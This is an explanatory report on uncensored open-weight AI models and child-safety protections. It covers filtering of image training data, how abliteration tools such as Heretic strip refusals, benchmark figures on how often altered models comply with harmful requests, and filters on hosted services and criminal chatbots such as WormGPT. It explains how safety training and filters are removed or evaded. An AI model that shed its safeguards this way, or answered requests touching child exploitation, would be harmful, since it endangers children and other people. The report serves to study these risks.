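*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes several earlier attempts to filter training images. The compilers of LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned images, removed child sexual abuse material by searching for keywords and for the digital fingerprints of known images. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.x went further and left out pictures that a program had rated as very likely to be sexual. Other researchers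 later found that these models could still produce sexually explicit images. Another team removed every picture of a person and then could not get its model to draw people, but few people want an image generator with that limitation.

Removing abuse material from the training data is not enough, because an image generator that has learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography may be able to combine the two without having seen an image of abuse. For this reason the child-safety organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human recommend removing images of children from any training set that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

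The maker of an adult image model who wants to avoid training on both sexual content and pictures of children would have to leave out the pictures of children, because the customers want sexual content.

Creţu and colleagues tested whether that works. They counted any depiction of a person under 18 as a child, including paintings and pictures that show only part of the body. They compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children from the image, the caption or both, and the best found 94% of them. If a training set contained 50 million pictures of children, a detector with that success rate would miss three million.

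The researchers then trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets. For legal and ethical reasons, they used images of a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse material, which they did not try to produce. People judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses and how old the child looked.

They measured protection by how many attempts it would take to get the forbidden picture. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. A filter may therefore greatly reduce the success rate and still give little protection. If it cuts *r* from 90% to 20%, someone who makes 12 attempts still has about a 93% chance of getting the picture, and each attempt may take only seconds.

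The real results were similar. Filtering made the stand-in harder to produce, but at most 12 attempts gave a high chance of success. The children in the pictures looked at least six years older than those generated by the unfiltered models, so the filter changed what the models learned about children but did not remove it.

The protection disappeared with open weights. When the researchers trained a filtered model further on ordinary pictures of children, it needed about as many attempts as a model that had never been filtered. This training could restore the missing concept even after a perfect filter. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. They argue that protecting an open-weight model would require making it about as hard to modify for this purpose as to train a new model from scratch.

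A child wearing glasses is an imperfect substitute for abuse material. Glasses are a small addition to a face, so abuse material might be harder for a filtered model to produce, and the figure of 12 attempts may not apply to it. The finding about open weights depends less on the choice of substitute, because further training gives the model back what the filter removed.

Filtering also had drawbacks for innocent users. The filtered models were worse at drawing things associated with children, such as playgrounds, and were less likely to draw a young woman when asked for a woman or a mother. The maker of an adult image model might welcome that last effect, since it has good reason to worry about a customer who asks for an adult and gets someone who looks 15. A filter that makes people look older could reduce such accidents, even though it can't stop a determined abuser.

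Makers of uncensored text models are much less able to use this method, because most of them start with another company's model and did not choose what it learned from. Nous could choose its own five million examples, but not the text Meta had used to train Llama. A lab that controlled all the text would face a harder version of the playground problem, since children appear in novels, medical advice, school lessons and family law. Removing every text that mentions children would make the model useless to most parents and teachers.

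## Refusals left after safety training is removed

Few people who uncensor a model remove its refusals one subject at a time. Most use abliteration, which suppresses refusal in general and so also weakens refusals they might have wanted to keep. By May 2026, abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumbered models uncensored in other ways, NPR reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, citing NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. What an abliterated model still refuses depends mostly on how much of the original lab's training remains after the edit.

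### Why abliteration spares nothing by default

An abliteration tool compares a model's internal activity on harmful requests with its activity on harmless ones. The harmful requests cover many subjects, so the main thing they have in common is that the model refuses them. The tool then edits the weights to weaken the pattern of activity associated with refusal. The comparison doesn't show why the model refused, so the edit weakens a refusal to write malware and a refusal to help a child abuser in the same way.

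A maker who wants to keep one of those refusals has to take an extra step, such as training it back in afterwards or limiting the change to one subject, as Ilya626 did with the computer-security adapter. Otherwise the edit applies to every subject. Two makers who run the same tool on the same model with the same settings will get much the same result, regardless of how strongly either objects to child sexual abuse material.

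### The dispute over Heretic's sample prompts

Heretic, the free program that automates abliteration, comes with a default set of harmful requests for this comparison. Another developer published the set before Heretic existed. It includes requests about hacking and terrorism, as well as requests for help with abusing a child without getting caught, distributing child sexual abuse material and teaching children to kill themselves.

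When programmers discussed Heretic online after its release in late 2025, some objected to these requests. One critic could not see how anybody would benefit from a model answering them, or how they related to intellectual diversity, which supporters had given as a reason for the tool. Another worried that Heretic would remove only refusals similar to those in the sample, stripping out protections that nearly everyone wants while leaving political censorship in place.

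Heretic's defenders replied that the critics had mistaken the sample's content for its purpose. In their view, the sample includes requests about child abuse and suicide because models refuse them most firmly. If one internal pattern governs all refusals, breaking the strongest ones also breaks the weaker ones, and nobody has to guess which subjects a lab has forbidden. One defender compared this to the American Civil Liberties Union defending Nazis' freedom of speech, on the theory that a right that holds in the worst case will hold in every other. A critic answered that Nazis, unlike language models, are people with rights. The reply was that free speech also protects people who want to listen.

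The defenders are right that someone can include a request in the sample without wanting the answer. Their claim that breaking the strongest refusals breaks all the others is only partly right, because the single pattern that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found controls much of refusal but not all of it. If the claim were fully right, abliterated models would refuse about equally little on every subject, but they still refuse more on some subjects than on others.

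The civil-liberties comparison is weaker, because the ACLU was defending speech that American law protects, and the law does not protect sexual depictions of real children. The defenders also concede the critics' main point, that the tool protects nothing. If the defenders are right about the sample, the refusals on child abuse are targets because they are so strong.

Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told NPR that AI is a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that criminals use it because it is a tool. He objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and he fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. Because his objection is to who decides, it would apply equally to a refusal that everybody supports. He is working to keep Heretic available in case sites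 such as Hugging Face remove abliterated models.

Most people who run Heretic, the tool behind more than half of the newest models in the 10a Labs census, have probably never read the sample. So they often don't deliberately keep even the most widely shared prohibition in the weights. Someone who would never knowingly help a child abuser may have published a model that does, or one that refuses only because the edit happened to leave that refusal in place.

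### What ten versions of one model still refuse

The best evidence on which refusals remain comes from Abliterlitics' comparison of altered Gemma 4 12B models. It covered ten abliterated versions from ten different makers, plus two adapters. The AI judge, GLM-5.2, read both the reasoning and the final answer in each response.

The original model complied with 21.0% of the 400 HarmBench requests, and the ten abliterated versions complied with 45.8% to 89.8%. The table gives the compliance rates by category, including the median of the ten versions.

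| HarmBench category | Requests | Original | Lowest of ten | Median of ten | Highest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 67 | 10.4% | 76.1% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| Misinformation | 65 | 27.7% | 73.8% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| Harmful content | 22 | 0.0% | 36.4% | 86.4% | 95.5% |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 0.0% | 17.9% | 82.1% | 100.0% |
| Illegal activity | 65 | 4.6% | 18.5% | 66.2% | 98.5% |
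| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 24.0% | 54.0% | 96.0% |
| Copyright | 100 | 56.0% | 24.0% | 53.5% | 77.0% |
| All requests | 400 | 21.0% | 45.8% | 74.4% | 89.8% |

Refusals of cybercrime requests almost disappeared. One version answered 10 of the 56 requests about chemical and biological weapons, while another answered all of them. Refusals of harassment requests were more likely to remain, but that category has only 25 requests, so each one changes the rate by four percentage points.

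How often the original model refused requests on a subject poorly predicts how often its uncensored versions will. Google's original model answered no requests in the categories of harassment, harmful content, and chemical and biological weapons. The median uncensored version answered 54% of harassment requests and more than 80% of requests in the other two categories.

Copyright requests make up a quarter of the test and narrow the overall gap between the original model and the abliterated versions, because the original already answered more than half of them. On the other 300 requests, the original complied with 9.3% and the abliterated versions with between 45.0% and 97.0%.

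The least compliant version's remaining refusals are probably ones that an outdated tool failed to remove, although their pattern looks deliberate. The version answered 76% of the cybercrime requests but only 18% of those on chemical and biological weapons. Abliterlitics reports that the maker used an old release of a tool called Apostate and expects newer releases to remove more refusals. An Apostate version of a smaller Gemma model answered 57% of the chemical and biological requests.

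Even the most compliant of the ten models refused two requests involving animal cruelty. None of the ten model cards compared earlier mentions animals, so these refusals presumably come from Google's training.

Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B*, the source of the figures for that smaller model, compares 23 altered versions. Nineteen had undergone abliteration, some with further training, and these complied with 58% to 100% of the same 400 requests. One version refused nothing, so refusals don't always remain. Harassment had the lowest median compliance rate of any category, at 80%, compared with 97% for cybercrime.

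Users can't predict much about what a version will refuse from its popularity or label. The most downloaded version, with about 796,000 downloads, is the OBLITERATUS model whose card includes a request not to harm real people. It answered 64% of the harassment requests, none of which Google's original had answered, but only 27% of the requests about chemical and biological weapons. Another version, which its maker claims has an uncensored lineage, complied with 30.8% of the requests, the same share as the original.

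Abliterlitics also found that two versions published under different names had identical weights, yet one complied with 394 requests and the other with 397. Differences of three or four requests between versions may therefore be noise, even though they can look large in a small category such as harassment.

### Telling a refusal from a failure

A model can fail to comply because it refuses or because it breaks down. Gemma 4 works through a problem in writing before it answers, and some altered versions repeat the same reasoning until they reach the length limit. Abliterlitics found that the original 12B model gave no final answer to 7.6% of 1,319 ordinary maths problems, while the most damaged abliterated version gave none to 38.2%. A model this damaged will also fail to answer many harmful requests, but those failures aren't refusals.

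On HarmBench, the ten abliterated versions left between 47 and 126 of the 400 requests without a final answer. The judge was instructed to count a response as a refusal if it looped endlessly without producing real content, or if it named the subject but did not deliver what the user had asked for.

The judge did not count every empty answer as a refusal. One version had 80 empty answers but only 41 recorded refusals, so the judge must have counted at least 39 of the empty answers as compliance, presumably because the harmful content was already in the reasoning.

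The number of true refusals can't be worked out from the published totals, because it is unclear how the judge counted empty answers. The most damaged version had 132 recorded refusals and 126 empty answers. It actually declined between six requests, if the judge counted every empty answer as a refusal, and 132, if the judge counted them all as compliance.

Copyright results are harder to interpret because a model may agree to reproduce song lyrics or a page of a novel but fail to recall the text. Six of the ten abliterated versions complied with fewer copyright requests than the original did. Weakening a model's refusals should not make it more protective of copyright, so these versions more likely failed to recall the text or got stuck trying.

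The two Gemma comparisons also seem to judge copyright requests differently, so their scores are very weak evidence of anyone's respect for copyright. The smaller original model complied with all 100 requests and the larger one with only 56, yet Abliterlitics describes the larger model as less strict about copyright than the smaller ones. A smaller model is unlikely to have memorised more books and songs, so one comparison probably counted an attempt as compliance, while the other required something closer to the real text.

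Abliterlitics similarly explains the results for chemical and biological weapons, saying the damaged versions of the smaller model scored low because they could no longer write coherent step-by-step chemistry. That may be true of the OBLITERATUS version, which left 24 of the 400 answers empty and ran out of room on 39. It is less convincing for two nearly identical versions that answered only 11% and 13% of the chemical and biological weapons requests. Each failed to comply 168 times, but neither had more than three empty answers or nine that ran out of room, so many of the failures were probably ordinary refusals.

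Whether a model refuses or fails matters less to somebody reading a single answer, since they don't get what they asked for either way. But makers want to fix failures, and a fixed version may answer the same request.

### How the counting method changes the result

Many makers publish a refusal count on their model cards, but the count can vary considerably with the method used. Heretic identifies refusals by words such as "disallowed". Its developer has acknowledged that this overstates refusals for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which may discuss refusing in their reasoning and then answer.

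Abliterlitics measured compliance with both an AI judge and a keyword count. The keyword count put one version's compliance 13.3 percentage points lower than the judge did, and another's 8.0 points higher. The version the judge rated most compliant ranked third by keyword count.

An AI judge can also be wrong, as the producer AEON-7 found by reading the answers. MindStudio's *Qwen3.8-27B AEON Uncensored* describes AEON-7's abliterated version of an Alibaba model. AEON-7 tested it on 100 harmful requests and 50 sexual ones, with a small Google model as judge. According to the judge, Alibaba's original refused essentially all of the harmful requests and 30 of the sexual ones. After abliteration, the judge still recorded 36 refusals of harmful requests and five of sexual ones.

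AEON-7's team then read every answer the judge had marked as a refusal and found no outright refusals. The table shows how they classified the 36 answers to harmful requests.

| What the answer did | Number |
|---|---|
| Contained what the user had asked for, usually in part or with a disclaimer | 25 |
| Withheld personal data about identifiable people | 6 |
| Steered the user elsewhere, mostly towards help with suicidal thoughts | 5 |

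By this reading, the model withheld what the user wanted in 11 of 100 cases, rather than 36. The team was advertising an uncensored model, so it had an interest in finding few refusals, and another reader might find some of the partial drafts evasive. Still, an answer that gives the instructions after a warning is not a refusal.

The 11 remaining refusals included replies to requests for personal data and replies about suicide. One request was for a real person's Social Security number, which the model almost certainly did not know, so it may have refused as much because it lacked the number as to protect privacy. Nous Research also wants its models to refuse on the subject of suicide, but nothing in MindStudio's account suggests that AEON-7 tried to keep those replies, and abliteration could easily have left them by accident.

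A compliance rate also doesn't measure how a model answers, so a vague, reluctant answer and one that urges the user on may both count as compliance. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to a plan for a bomb with cheerful praise. He worries more about this encouragement than about the information, particularly when the user has no other social contact.

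### A broader sample of models

The Gemma comparisons cover two models from one company. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Bahrad Sokhansanj tested five unaltered models and 20 altered ones built on Llama, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and others. He wrote 50 requests with the help of an AI model, choosing them partly to reflect European and Chinese regulations. On average, the altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. The number of parameters made no consistent difference to compliance.

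20% of the altered models' responses did not comply. Most of these were refusals or evasions, since only 3.2% of all responses were errors or nonsense.

Sokhansanj also took unusual care with the judging, classifying 300 responses by hand and comparing five AI judges' verdicts with his own. GPT-5 agreed with him 99.7% of the time on whether a response complied, and he used it for the results. Llama 3.3 70B agreed only 68.3% of the time, so using it could have produced very different figures.

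On harmful instructions, compliance rose from practically zero in the unaltered models to more than 75% in the altered ones, one of the largest changes. The exact figure is not very reliable, because the category appears to consist of only three requests, about making a drug, defrauding elderly people and pressuring somebody into self-harm. Compliance also rose steeply on fraud and manipulation. On misinformation aimed at Europe, the change started from a higher level, about 30% compliance in the unaltered models.

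Removing safety training increased compliance least for requests involving bias, such as requests to argue that women are less suited to leading technology companies or to write loan criteria that disadvantage North African immigrants. Sokhansanj suggests that people who uncensor models may not care much about permitting bias and may focus their training examples on other subjects.

That explanation works for models whose makers chose training examples. But 15 of the 20 altered models have "abliterated" in their names, and ordinary abliteration does not let a maker favour one subject over another. A model can also answer a question about women's supposed unsuitability by disputing it, which a judge would not count as compliance. The original labs may have trained the models to respond this way, in which case removing refusals would leave such answers mostly unchanged.

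Removing refusals clearly affected political censorship too, not only the subjects Western users find most offensive. Altered DeepSeek models complied with 74% of the requests that Sokhansanj had written to test Chinese rules, compared with 50% of the general ones. He collected his models before Heretic came out, so these results don't settle how that tool affects political censorship.

The journal published a two-page correction to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* on January 14, 2026, and anyone who needs the exact figures should check both.

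### The least measured prohibition

None of these tests, including HarmBench, gives a compliance rate for sexual content involving children. Sokhansanj's closest request seems to be for a voice assistant that tricks children into revealing their parents' financial details. AEON-7 tested 50 sexual requests, but MindStudio does not describe their subjects.

The AI security company Alice did include the wider subject of child exploitation in a test, which its co-founder describes in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026). Alice used Heretic on six models and then gave them 110 requests in six categories: child exploitation, biological weapons, chemical weapons, malware, phishing and violent extremism. The altered models complied with 96% to 100% of the requests.

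Orr does not report results by category, but the overall compliance rates are high enough to limit how many requests the models could have refused in any one category. One model, a version of Nvidia's Nemotron, went from refusing every request to answering every request, so it must have answered all those about child exploitation. A model that complied with 96% of requests refused about four. If the six categories were equal in size, each had about 18 requests, so that model answered about 14 of the 18 on child exploitation even if all four refusals were in that category.

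This is the most direct evidence that ordinary abliteration removes refusals about child exploitation too, but Alice sells protection against dangerous AI, so alarming results are good for its business. "Child exploitation" could also mean advice on contacting or deceiving children rather than sexual descriptions of them, and Orr's published examples include no request from that category.

Better figures do not exist largely because of the law. To measure compliance, a researcher sends a request, saves the model's response and has a person or another AI model judge it. Many researchers also publish the responses so that others can check the verdicts, as Sokhansanj and Abliterlitics did. If a model complied with a request for child sexual abuse material, sending the request and saving the response could amount to producing and possessing that material. Publishing the response, or sending it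 to an AI judge on another company's servers, could amount to distribution. In many places these are crimes even if the researcher only wanted to test a safeguard.

The legal risk is greatest with images, because some countries' laws don't cover written descriptions. Creţu and colleagues avoided this risk by using a child wearing glasses as a stand-in, but that method can't show whether an altered language model still refuses the real request.

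A tester could avoid generating most of the material by stopping the model after its first sentence and recording only whether it had begun to refuse, but the result would often be wrong. Many of the 25 answers that AEON-7's judge misclassified had disclaimers around the content, and a test that stopped at the disclaimer would have counted them as refusals.

Legal risk does not explain the whole gap, because a researcher can ask a model how abusers win a child's trust, and save the answer, without producing any sexual material. Alice evidently tested requests about child exploitation, and Nous Research included harm to minors in RefusalBench. Heretic's default sample contains several such requests, so the refusal counts on many model cards may partly reflect them. Each published result is a single total, although the testers could have counted the answers about children separately.

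## Filters on services that host uncensored models

A company that runs an uncensored model on its own servers can block requests in ways that the maker of a downloadable model cannot. Its terms of use can forbid certain requests, and it can suspend users who keep breaking the rules. Some services check requests before the model receives them. The company can also give the model instructions, often called a system prompt, before each conversation. The model may refuse a request because of its training. If it answers, another program can check the answer before the user sees it.

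Most of these layers vanish when somebody runs the same weights at home.

| Layer | On a hosted service | Same weights at home |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | The company can forbid uses and withdraw the service | Only the model's licence applies |
| Standing instructions | The company writes them, though it may let customers remove them | The user writes them or does without |
| The model's training | Any remaining refusals apply | The same refusals apply |
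| Check on the output | The company can blur or withhold an answer | None, unless the user installs one |
| Account action | The company can suspend a user | There is no account |

Venice.ai's role-play model became the default for all Venice users under the name Venice Uncensored, according to dphn, which also offers the weights for download. Anyone who downloads them gets the same trained model without the other layers Venice adds to its service.

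### What Venice.ai forbids

Venice's advertised refusal rate of 2.2% describes only the Dolphin model it commissioned, so the service could still filter that model's output. A single refusal in a test of 45 questions would give the same rate. The model could also refuse every question on one narrow subject and still score 2.2% if the test included few questions on it.

Venice's public position would justify few prohibitions. Axios reported that the company launched using a model from Nous Research and promised not to censor answers. Chris (2025) interviewed its co-founder, Erik Voorhees, in *Brainstorm, Summarize Documents, Research, Write, and Edit Your Text in Seconds*. Voorhees argued that no exchange with a machine can be unethical "because there is no victim". He accepted that someone might later use what a model wrote to do harm, but thought this was no more reason to limit a model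 than to limit a pencil.

Venice's technical documentation is less absolute. In its *Introduction*, a guide for programmers, Venice offers generation "without restrictive content policies" but also lists labels that its servers can attach to a result. One label marks content that violates Venice's content policies, and another marks images that violate its policies for adult models. The guide does not describe these policies or what follows a violation.

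Another label marks images that contain minors. Most pictures of children are innocent, so the label probably exists to help stop customers from sexualising minors. If so, Venice has made an exception that is inconsistent with Voorhees's argument.

Venice's *Image Generation* describes a separate filter, Safe Venice, as blurring adult content by default, and customers can switch it off. Dataconomy lists switching it off among the benefits of a paid account, so Venice evidently regards adult images as something to sell.

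Venice's terms set a minimum age of 13, according to AirDroid. That is a very low limit for a service that sells explicit images. AirDroid's reviewer never had to prove their age, with or without an account. AirDroid sells parental-control software, so it has an interest in making parents worry.

Venice also gives its models standing instructions, known as a system prompt, which the company says are meant to ensure "uncensored and natural model responses". Customers who build their own products on the service can leave these instructions out. But an anonymous customer complained to the company, in *"Removing the system prompt" does not completely remove venice.ai's system prompt*, that some of them remain after a customer switches them off. The customer also said that the instructions prohibit sexually explicit content involving minors and tell the model to deny requests "inciting or involving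 violence".

This is weak evidence. The customer does not explain where the wording came from, and language models often invent plausible instructions when someone asks what theirs are. If a model still refuses without the standing instructions, the refusal could also come from its training. And a ban on everything involving violence would rule out most war novels and crime fiction, which seems inconsistent with the rest of what Venice sells.

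The rule about minors is easier to believe because Venice already labels images of minors. In the complaint, the customer accepts that content involving minors "may remain restricted" but asks Venice to permit everything else.

### Refusals from the models Venice resells

Many of the refusals that Venice's customers see come from other companies' models. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs found that Venice sold access to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini alongside its uncensored range. That range included image generators for adult content and a version of GLM 4.7 Flash altered with Heretic.

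Venice's *Why are my videos being blocked?* attributes blocked videos entirely to the policies of the models' creators, and names OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo as particularly strict. Venice's July 2026 documentation also warns that customers who ask for several versions of an image may get fewer, because the provider can refuse some of them.

In 2025 even Venice's own image editor had limits of this kind. According to Venice's *API Spec*, the editor's model, Flux Kontext Dev, blocked explicit sexual imagery, real-world violence or gore, and any attempt to sexualise minors or make adults look like children. A customer could presumably make an explicit picture with one Venice tool and be unable to edit it with another. Venice had no objection to explicit pictures of adults, so that block reflects the model it used. Venice may well have agreed with the block on sexualising minors, but the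 editor's limits can't confirm that.

Venice has become more tolerant of other companies' refusals as it has grown. It stated in the same documentation that it used only open-source models, and Voorhees said in the 2025 interview that it tested models for censorship and did not list them all. It now sells closed models and complains about how strict they are. Presumably enough customers were willing to put up with refusals to get the best video and text models.

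### What Venice can enforce without storing prompts

Venice promises not to store what customers write or what the models answer. Venice's *Who can access my data and chat conversations?* says the chat history stays encrypted in the customer's browser, where neither Venice nor any third party can access it. But Venice's *Privacy* says that for the models Venice calls anonymous, the company that runs the model can still read the prompt, although Venice hides the customer's identity from it.

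Some customers think this promise rules out filtering. Safe Venice covers only images. In *Expanding "Safe Venice" Mode to Include LLM Inputs/Outputs*, a user asked the company to extend it to text. A commenter replied that Venice would have to read every prompt, which would break its privacy promise.

A program can check a prompt in memory and block it without anyone reading or storing it. ElectronHub, which resells access to AI models, does roughly this. It tells customers that it can't see their conversations, but it automatically scans requests and blocks those it flags before they reach the model's provider. The filter covers child sexual abuse material, instructions for making drugs, bombs or weapons, and other content that could cause real-world harm.

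The start-up Abliteration makes a similar promise about storage in *Zero Retention*, but it could still be running a filter on its servers.

Because Venice discards prompts, it can do little after it blocks a request. If it learns that a customer has been making abuse material, it can't look through the customer's earlier requests, and it has little to give the police. If a filter blocks a request by mistake, nobody can read the request and clear the customer.

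Venice does keep some records, partly to prevent abuse. These include account details, IP addresses, the time of each request and the model used. It could count how often a filter flagged each account and suspend customers who reached a set number of flags, but it would then be punishing people based on a count it could not check.

A service can avoid some of these problems by keeping only what a filter flags. DuckDuckGo, the search company, also offers private access to chatbots. An outside moderation company looks for child sexual abuse material in every image and file that users upload. DuckDuckGo keeps only the flagged uploads and reports them to the authorities. Its users have nearly as much privacy as Venice's, except when the scanner flags an innocent family photograph.

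Venice also offers end-to-end encryption, which prevents even automatic checks of prompts on its ordinary servers. The customer's device encrypts the prompt, and only the sealed section of hardware that runs the model can decrypt it. NEAR AI (2026), Venice's partner for this service, advertises that nobody can see the data, not even the owner of the machines. According to AI Productivity, 11 models are available this way, including Venice Uncensored 1.1.

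Venice could put a filter inside the sealed section. Without one, a customer who uses an uncensored model this way has about as much freedom as somebody running the weights at home. The terms of use still apply, but Venice cannot see when a customer breaks them.

### AI Horde's single prohibition

AI Horde is a free network whose volunteers lend their computers to generate images for other people. *AI-powered anti-CSAM filter for Stable Diffusion*, by the network's founder, db0, describes its main safeguard, a filter for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). db0 banned such images from the start, without exceptions, despite being unsure whether generating them for private use was illegal.

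Volunteers can refuse to generate other subjects, such as gore, on their own machines without imposing that choice on the other volunteers. db0 therefore leaves most disagreements about content to individuals and imposes one rule on everybody. This sets out priorities more clearly than most model cards do, and db0 spent weeks working to enforce the rule.

The filter first checks the text of the request for signs that the user wants abuse material. Once the volunteer's computer has generated an image, a recognition program estimates how well the image matches a list of words related to childhood or sex. The filter censors an image only when it finds both, so users can still generate non-sexual pictures of children and pornography without children. Suspicious wording in the request makes the image check slightly stricter, which causes fewer mistakes than blocking every request with that wording.

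The filter consistently censored nude pictures of pregnant women by mistake, because the recognition program associated them with the word "infant". db0 made the filter check for pregnancy too, and require stronger evidence of an infant when it detected a pregnancy. Anime caused most of the remaining errors in db0's tests, since women drawn in that style tend to look very young.

A filter that looks for something rare can produce many false accusations even if its error rate is low, and abusive requests are presumably a small share of the total. Suppose one image in 1,000 is abusive, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million images, it would correctly censor 950 and wrongly censor 9,990, so more than 90% of its flags would be mistakes. These rates are invented, and db0 does not publish the real ones.

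A record of the supposed offence is more serious than a lost picture, which most people can tolerate. One volunteer said the filter had caught one of his dozens of images, although he had only ever asked for mature women. He disliked that a log somewhere now linked his username to child sexual abuse material, and he was considering permanently withdrawing his computer from the network.

The filter also affects other users. db0 blocked VPNs, which hide a user's internet address. This made the network less private for people who had done nothing wrong. Every image also needs an extra check on a volunteer's machine, and another commenter asked when censoring the images would take more computing power than generating them.

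The most hostile commenter rejected the prohibition itself, arguing, like Voorhees, that a generated image has no victim. He argued that unlimited artificial material would destroy the market for real material and so protect children. He claimed that "all statistics" supported him but cited none. He also wanted db0 to let each volunteer decide whether to apply the filter.

db0 replied that volunteers did not want to generate such images and faced "very real risks" if anyone found them on their machines. The network's own servers faced the same danger, so leaving the decision to each volunteer would not have solved the problem. Another commenter defended the filter as a way of keeping the network out of legal trouble and advised the critic to complain to lawmakers instead.

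The critic's argument is also weak because some generated images depict real children, who are certainly victims. A filter that detects children and sexual content can't distinguish those images from images of invented children.

A handful of comments can't show what volunteers in general thought, and the only commenter who mentioned running a machine for the network objected to a false alarm rather than to the rule. db0 also pointed out that the software is free and that anyone can run a version without the filter. The filter therefore prevents these images only on AI Horde.

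### Civitai's generator filters

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, also lets users generate images. In December 2023, an investigation by 404 Media found users trying to make sexual images of children, and of real people without their consent. OctoML, which did the computing for the generator, had already noticed these attempts, and its executives said that some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography".

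404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes two measures that Civitai introduced on the day the investigation appeared. One was an embedding, a small add-on that steers what an image model draws. Civitai applied it automatically whenever a request had a mature theme, to push the model away from drawing children.

AI Horde's filter withholds a suspicious picture, whereas Civitai's tool changes what is generated. Somebody who asks for an adult gets an adult, perhaps a slightly older-looking one, and nobody is falsely accused. But the tool doesn't identify people who are trying to make abuse material. It also isn't guaranteed to work, since Civitai said it worked only as far as the technology allowed. By that evening Civitai had applied it to more than 1.4 million images, the great majority of them presumably meant to show adults.

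The other measure blocked requests that paired celebrities' names with sexual terms. It worked for two very famous singers when 404 Media tested it, but the generator still produced sexual images of other celebrities. A longer list would have helped those celebrities, but not a classmate or a former partner, whose name wouldn't be on it. Civitai later made its rules on real people much stricter.

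OctoML then added its own, far blunter filter. It refused even a simple request for a nude woman, and a Civitai community manager warned users that it would probably block safe images too. OctoML had at first indicated that it would keep working with Civitai, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*, but ended the relationship within days.

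Civitai introduced the restrictions on children and celebrities itself, but it told users to complain to OctoML about the block on nudity and changed suppliers because of it. One user guessed that 90% of the site's content was unsuitable for work, but Civitai's chief executive, Justin Maier, had put the share rated "PG-13 or above" at under 20%.

Bad publicity must have played a part in Civitai's own restrictions, since it introduced them on the day of the investigation. In Thorn's *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report* (2024), Civitai reported on its progress on nine child-safety commitments, which covered much more than the generator. It reported no remaining gaps on one and some progress on four. It had not started on two, and the other two did not apply to it. Thorn relied on the company's own reports, so actual progress may have been worse.

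### Published rules of role-play services

Services for written role-play must judge a character's age from the text alone, and the text may be vague or inconsistent.

Latitude, which makes the story game AI Dungeon, says in *What triggers the AI filter?* that the filter's "only intended trigger" is "content suggesting, promoting, or glorifying sexual exploitation of children". By writing "intended", Latitude concedes that the filter sometimes catches other things. A novelist could reasonably worry about "suggesting", because a story that condemns abuse may still have to suggest that it happened.

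JanitorAI, where users create characters for chatbots to play, is stricter about doubtful cases. Its moderators may remove a character as "Minor Content" if its age is vague or contradictory, even if nothing confirms that the character is a child. Creators can't dispute the label. The site may also delete characters or permanently close accounts without warning.

JanitorAI's rule will sometimes punish creators who were only careless, but a rule that required proof would be very hard to enforce because the creator decides what the text reveals. JanitorAI's rule applies to the character's description, which moderators can review before or after anyone uses it, while Latitude's filter applies to the story. An acceptable character can still end up in a forbidden scene, so checking descriptions is not enough to enforce a ban on what people write with the characters.

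dphn built Venice's role-play model for the service's characters, aiming to make "the most uncensored version of Mistral 24B", and the model card lists no forbidden uses. Any rule about the characters' ages would have to come from Venice, which can't read the conversations of customers who use end-to-end encryption.

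## Rules set by sellers of AI to criminals

Venice and AI Horde want lawful customers, so they have reason to block some requests. Other sellers advertise AI to people who want to commit crimes, and a few of them also say they prohibit some uses. The best-documented case is WormGPT, a chatbot that lasted about two months in the summer of 2023.

### What WormGPT's seller said he had banned

A seller who called himself Last offered WormGPT on HackForums, a large English-language forum with a busy market in hacking tools. He advertised it as a tool that "lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff". According to Krebs on Security (2023), licences cost 500 to 5,000 euros, and about 200 people had paid for the service. Last had previously sold a program that steals data and records what people type. He launched WormGPT with the disclaimer "We are not responsible if you use this tool for doing bad ...",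 which is much like the disclaimers on model cards.

The journalist Brian Krebs traced Last to Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. Morais told him that WormGPT now prohibited anything related to murder, drug trafficking, kidnapping, child sexual abuse material, financial crime and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. He was also working on a block for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier to get a company to pay a false invoice. WormGPT could still write such emails, he said, but most would be incomplete.

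The list left out malware in general. In late July, Last was still telling forum members that WormGPT could write malware that almost no antivirus program would detect. He made similar claims on Exploit, a more serious crime forum. Using such malware to steal bank passwords is the kind of financial crime that Morais said he had prohibited.

The list also left out suicide and bombs. Nous Research wants a model to refuse in three categories, and only harm to minors clearly overlaps with the list, although a ban on kidnapping would cover some human trafficking.

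Krebs published his article on August 8, and the seller closed WormGPT the same day, according to the security company SOCRadar. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* reports that one of the developers had announced changes to the service only a day before announcing its closure. In the closing post, the developer blamed media attention and called WormGPT "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Some forum users decided that the whole thing had been a scam. The list of banned subjects comes from Morais, and Krebs does not report testing whether WormGPT refused any of them.

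### Conviction, fear or publicity

Morais may have meant what he said. He told Krebs that he had started selling on hacking forums to help his parents with money and now wanted to return to legitimate security work. But if he objected to making child sexual abuse material, he could have blocked it from the first day. He also kept advertising undetectable malware, which he would not have done if he had given up crime.

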